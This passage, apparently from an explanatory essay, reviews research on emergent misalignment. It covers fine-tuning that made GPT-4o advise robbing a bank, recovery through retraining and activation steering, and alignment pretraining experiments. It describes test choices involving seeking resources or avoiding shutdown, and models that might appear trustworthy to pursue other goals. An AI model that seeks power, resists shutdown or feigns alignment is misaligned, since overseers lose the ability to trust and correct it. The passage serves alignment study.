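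These results do not show that good conduct takes 30 times less training than misconduct. The 6,000 examples were not the smallest number that could have caused the problem, and OpenAI had already done far more training to teach GPT-4o to behave well. Recovering a skill usually takes less practice than learning it. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct also had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

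Differences in length between safe and risky training answers can make a model falsely appear to recover quickly from misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice didn't make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. This is a reason to check the OpenAI result for similar problems, though it doesn't refute that result, which used different data.

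Changing a model's internal activity directly can also restore good behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. They then added a pattern of activity that they had already identified in the original model and linked to honesty. This raised the fine-tuned model's honesty score from 46.2 per cent to between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the method, compared with 56.3 per cent for the original model.

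So the misaligned model still had its representation of honesty, but bad training had changed how much that representation affected its answers. Making the model more honest reduced misaligned answers only to between 20 and 25 per cent, so honesty was just part of what had gone wrong.

### Teaching good conduct from the start

These restoration experiments all begin with a model already trained to behave well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to measuring the original cost. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying what the models read about AI. They then asked the models how an AI should act in thousands of situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The misaligned choice usually brought an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

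Researchers generated documents about AI systems in situations similar to those in some of the questions. They held back the other questions to see whether the documents' lessons would carry over.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
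| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text in both cases, but in this experiment they were more effective at teaching aligned conduct. Stories of good conduct reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points from a starting rate of 45 per cent. Stories of bad conduct raised them by only six points, though there was room for a rise of 55.

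Adding it late also took little data. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of aligned stories at the end of another model's pretraining, less than a thousandth of all the text it was trained on. After later training as a helpful assistant, that model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on such stories throughout.

The loss in ability was small. Average scores on seven tests fell by two to four percentage points, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for enough training runs to find out how much of this was chance. This is one of the few available measurements of the kind of handicap that worried Christiano, but a loss of a few points on school-style tests can't be converted into a chance of winning a race.

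Ordinary safety training, with about 150,000 examples of safe conversations and 26,000 safety-related comparisons between answers, was less effective on these questions. After this training, the model first trained on ordinary web text still made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, even when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose earlier training included aligned stories. But the safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, not AI systems seeking power, so the comparison isn't a fair test of safety training in general.

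These models were far smaller than the leading ones and only had to choose between two written options. They may have learned which answer people expect from a good AI without becoming much less likely to take resources in a long task.

### Whether good conduct lasts

Further training can undo good conduct even when nobody intends it to. An earlier write-up of the pretraining experiment, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that harmless fine-tuning weakened the effects of safety training, and the models drifted back towards their behaviour at the end of pretraining. Models whose pretraining material about AI was all positive became more aligned as they drifted. Values learned early may therefore take less work to maintain than values added at the end of training.

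Tice and colleagues also tested whether training a model on text about well-behaved AI would prevent emergent misalignment, and it did not. A model could therefore learn what good AI systems do, act accordingly in thousands of test situations, and still behave worse after narrow training on something else.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach malice, so part of the misalignment may come from models losing some of the effects of their earlier safety training.

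The share of bad examples also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong. With code, it appeared when three-quarters of the examples were insecure. A feature linked to misaligned characters became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, before the usual tests showed any problem. Developers may be able to use such features as an early warning.

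### From conduct to final goals

These experiments compare patterns of behavior, usually in answers that another AI model has graded. None directly compares how much data and computing power it takes to give an agent one final goal rather than another. To do that, researchers would need two equally able agents, one with the goal of human flourishing and one with the goal of making paperclips, and a way to confirm that each had its intended goal.

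A model's behavior can make its goals seem worse or better than they are. If a model recommends tyranny when asked how it would rule the world, it may be imitating a fictional villain, and might do nothing to gain power if it had the chance. A model may also give admirable answers because it expects that appearing trustworthy will help it achieve some other goal. The internal features help somewhat because they reveal part of what produces an answer, but a feature for toxic characters isn't a final goal either.

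However, an aligned target can be a pattern of conduct, so the results are still relevant to its cost. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that safety depends mostly on motives to reject opportunities to go rogue (act against human control). An AI with such motives does not need to share people's hopes for the distant future. It does not even need very human-like concepts, as long as it behaves safely whenever it actually encounters a dangerous opportunity.

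An AI system that already knows human values needs much less additional information to represent the aligned goal. It has to recognise deception, theft and resistance to shutdown, which existing models can already discuss at length. Most of the remaining difficulty is in making the system reliably refuse to do these things, including in situations that developers can't safely recreate. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests, but after further training on 6,000 examples of bad car maintenance advice, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.
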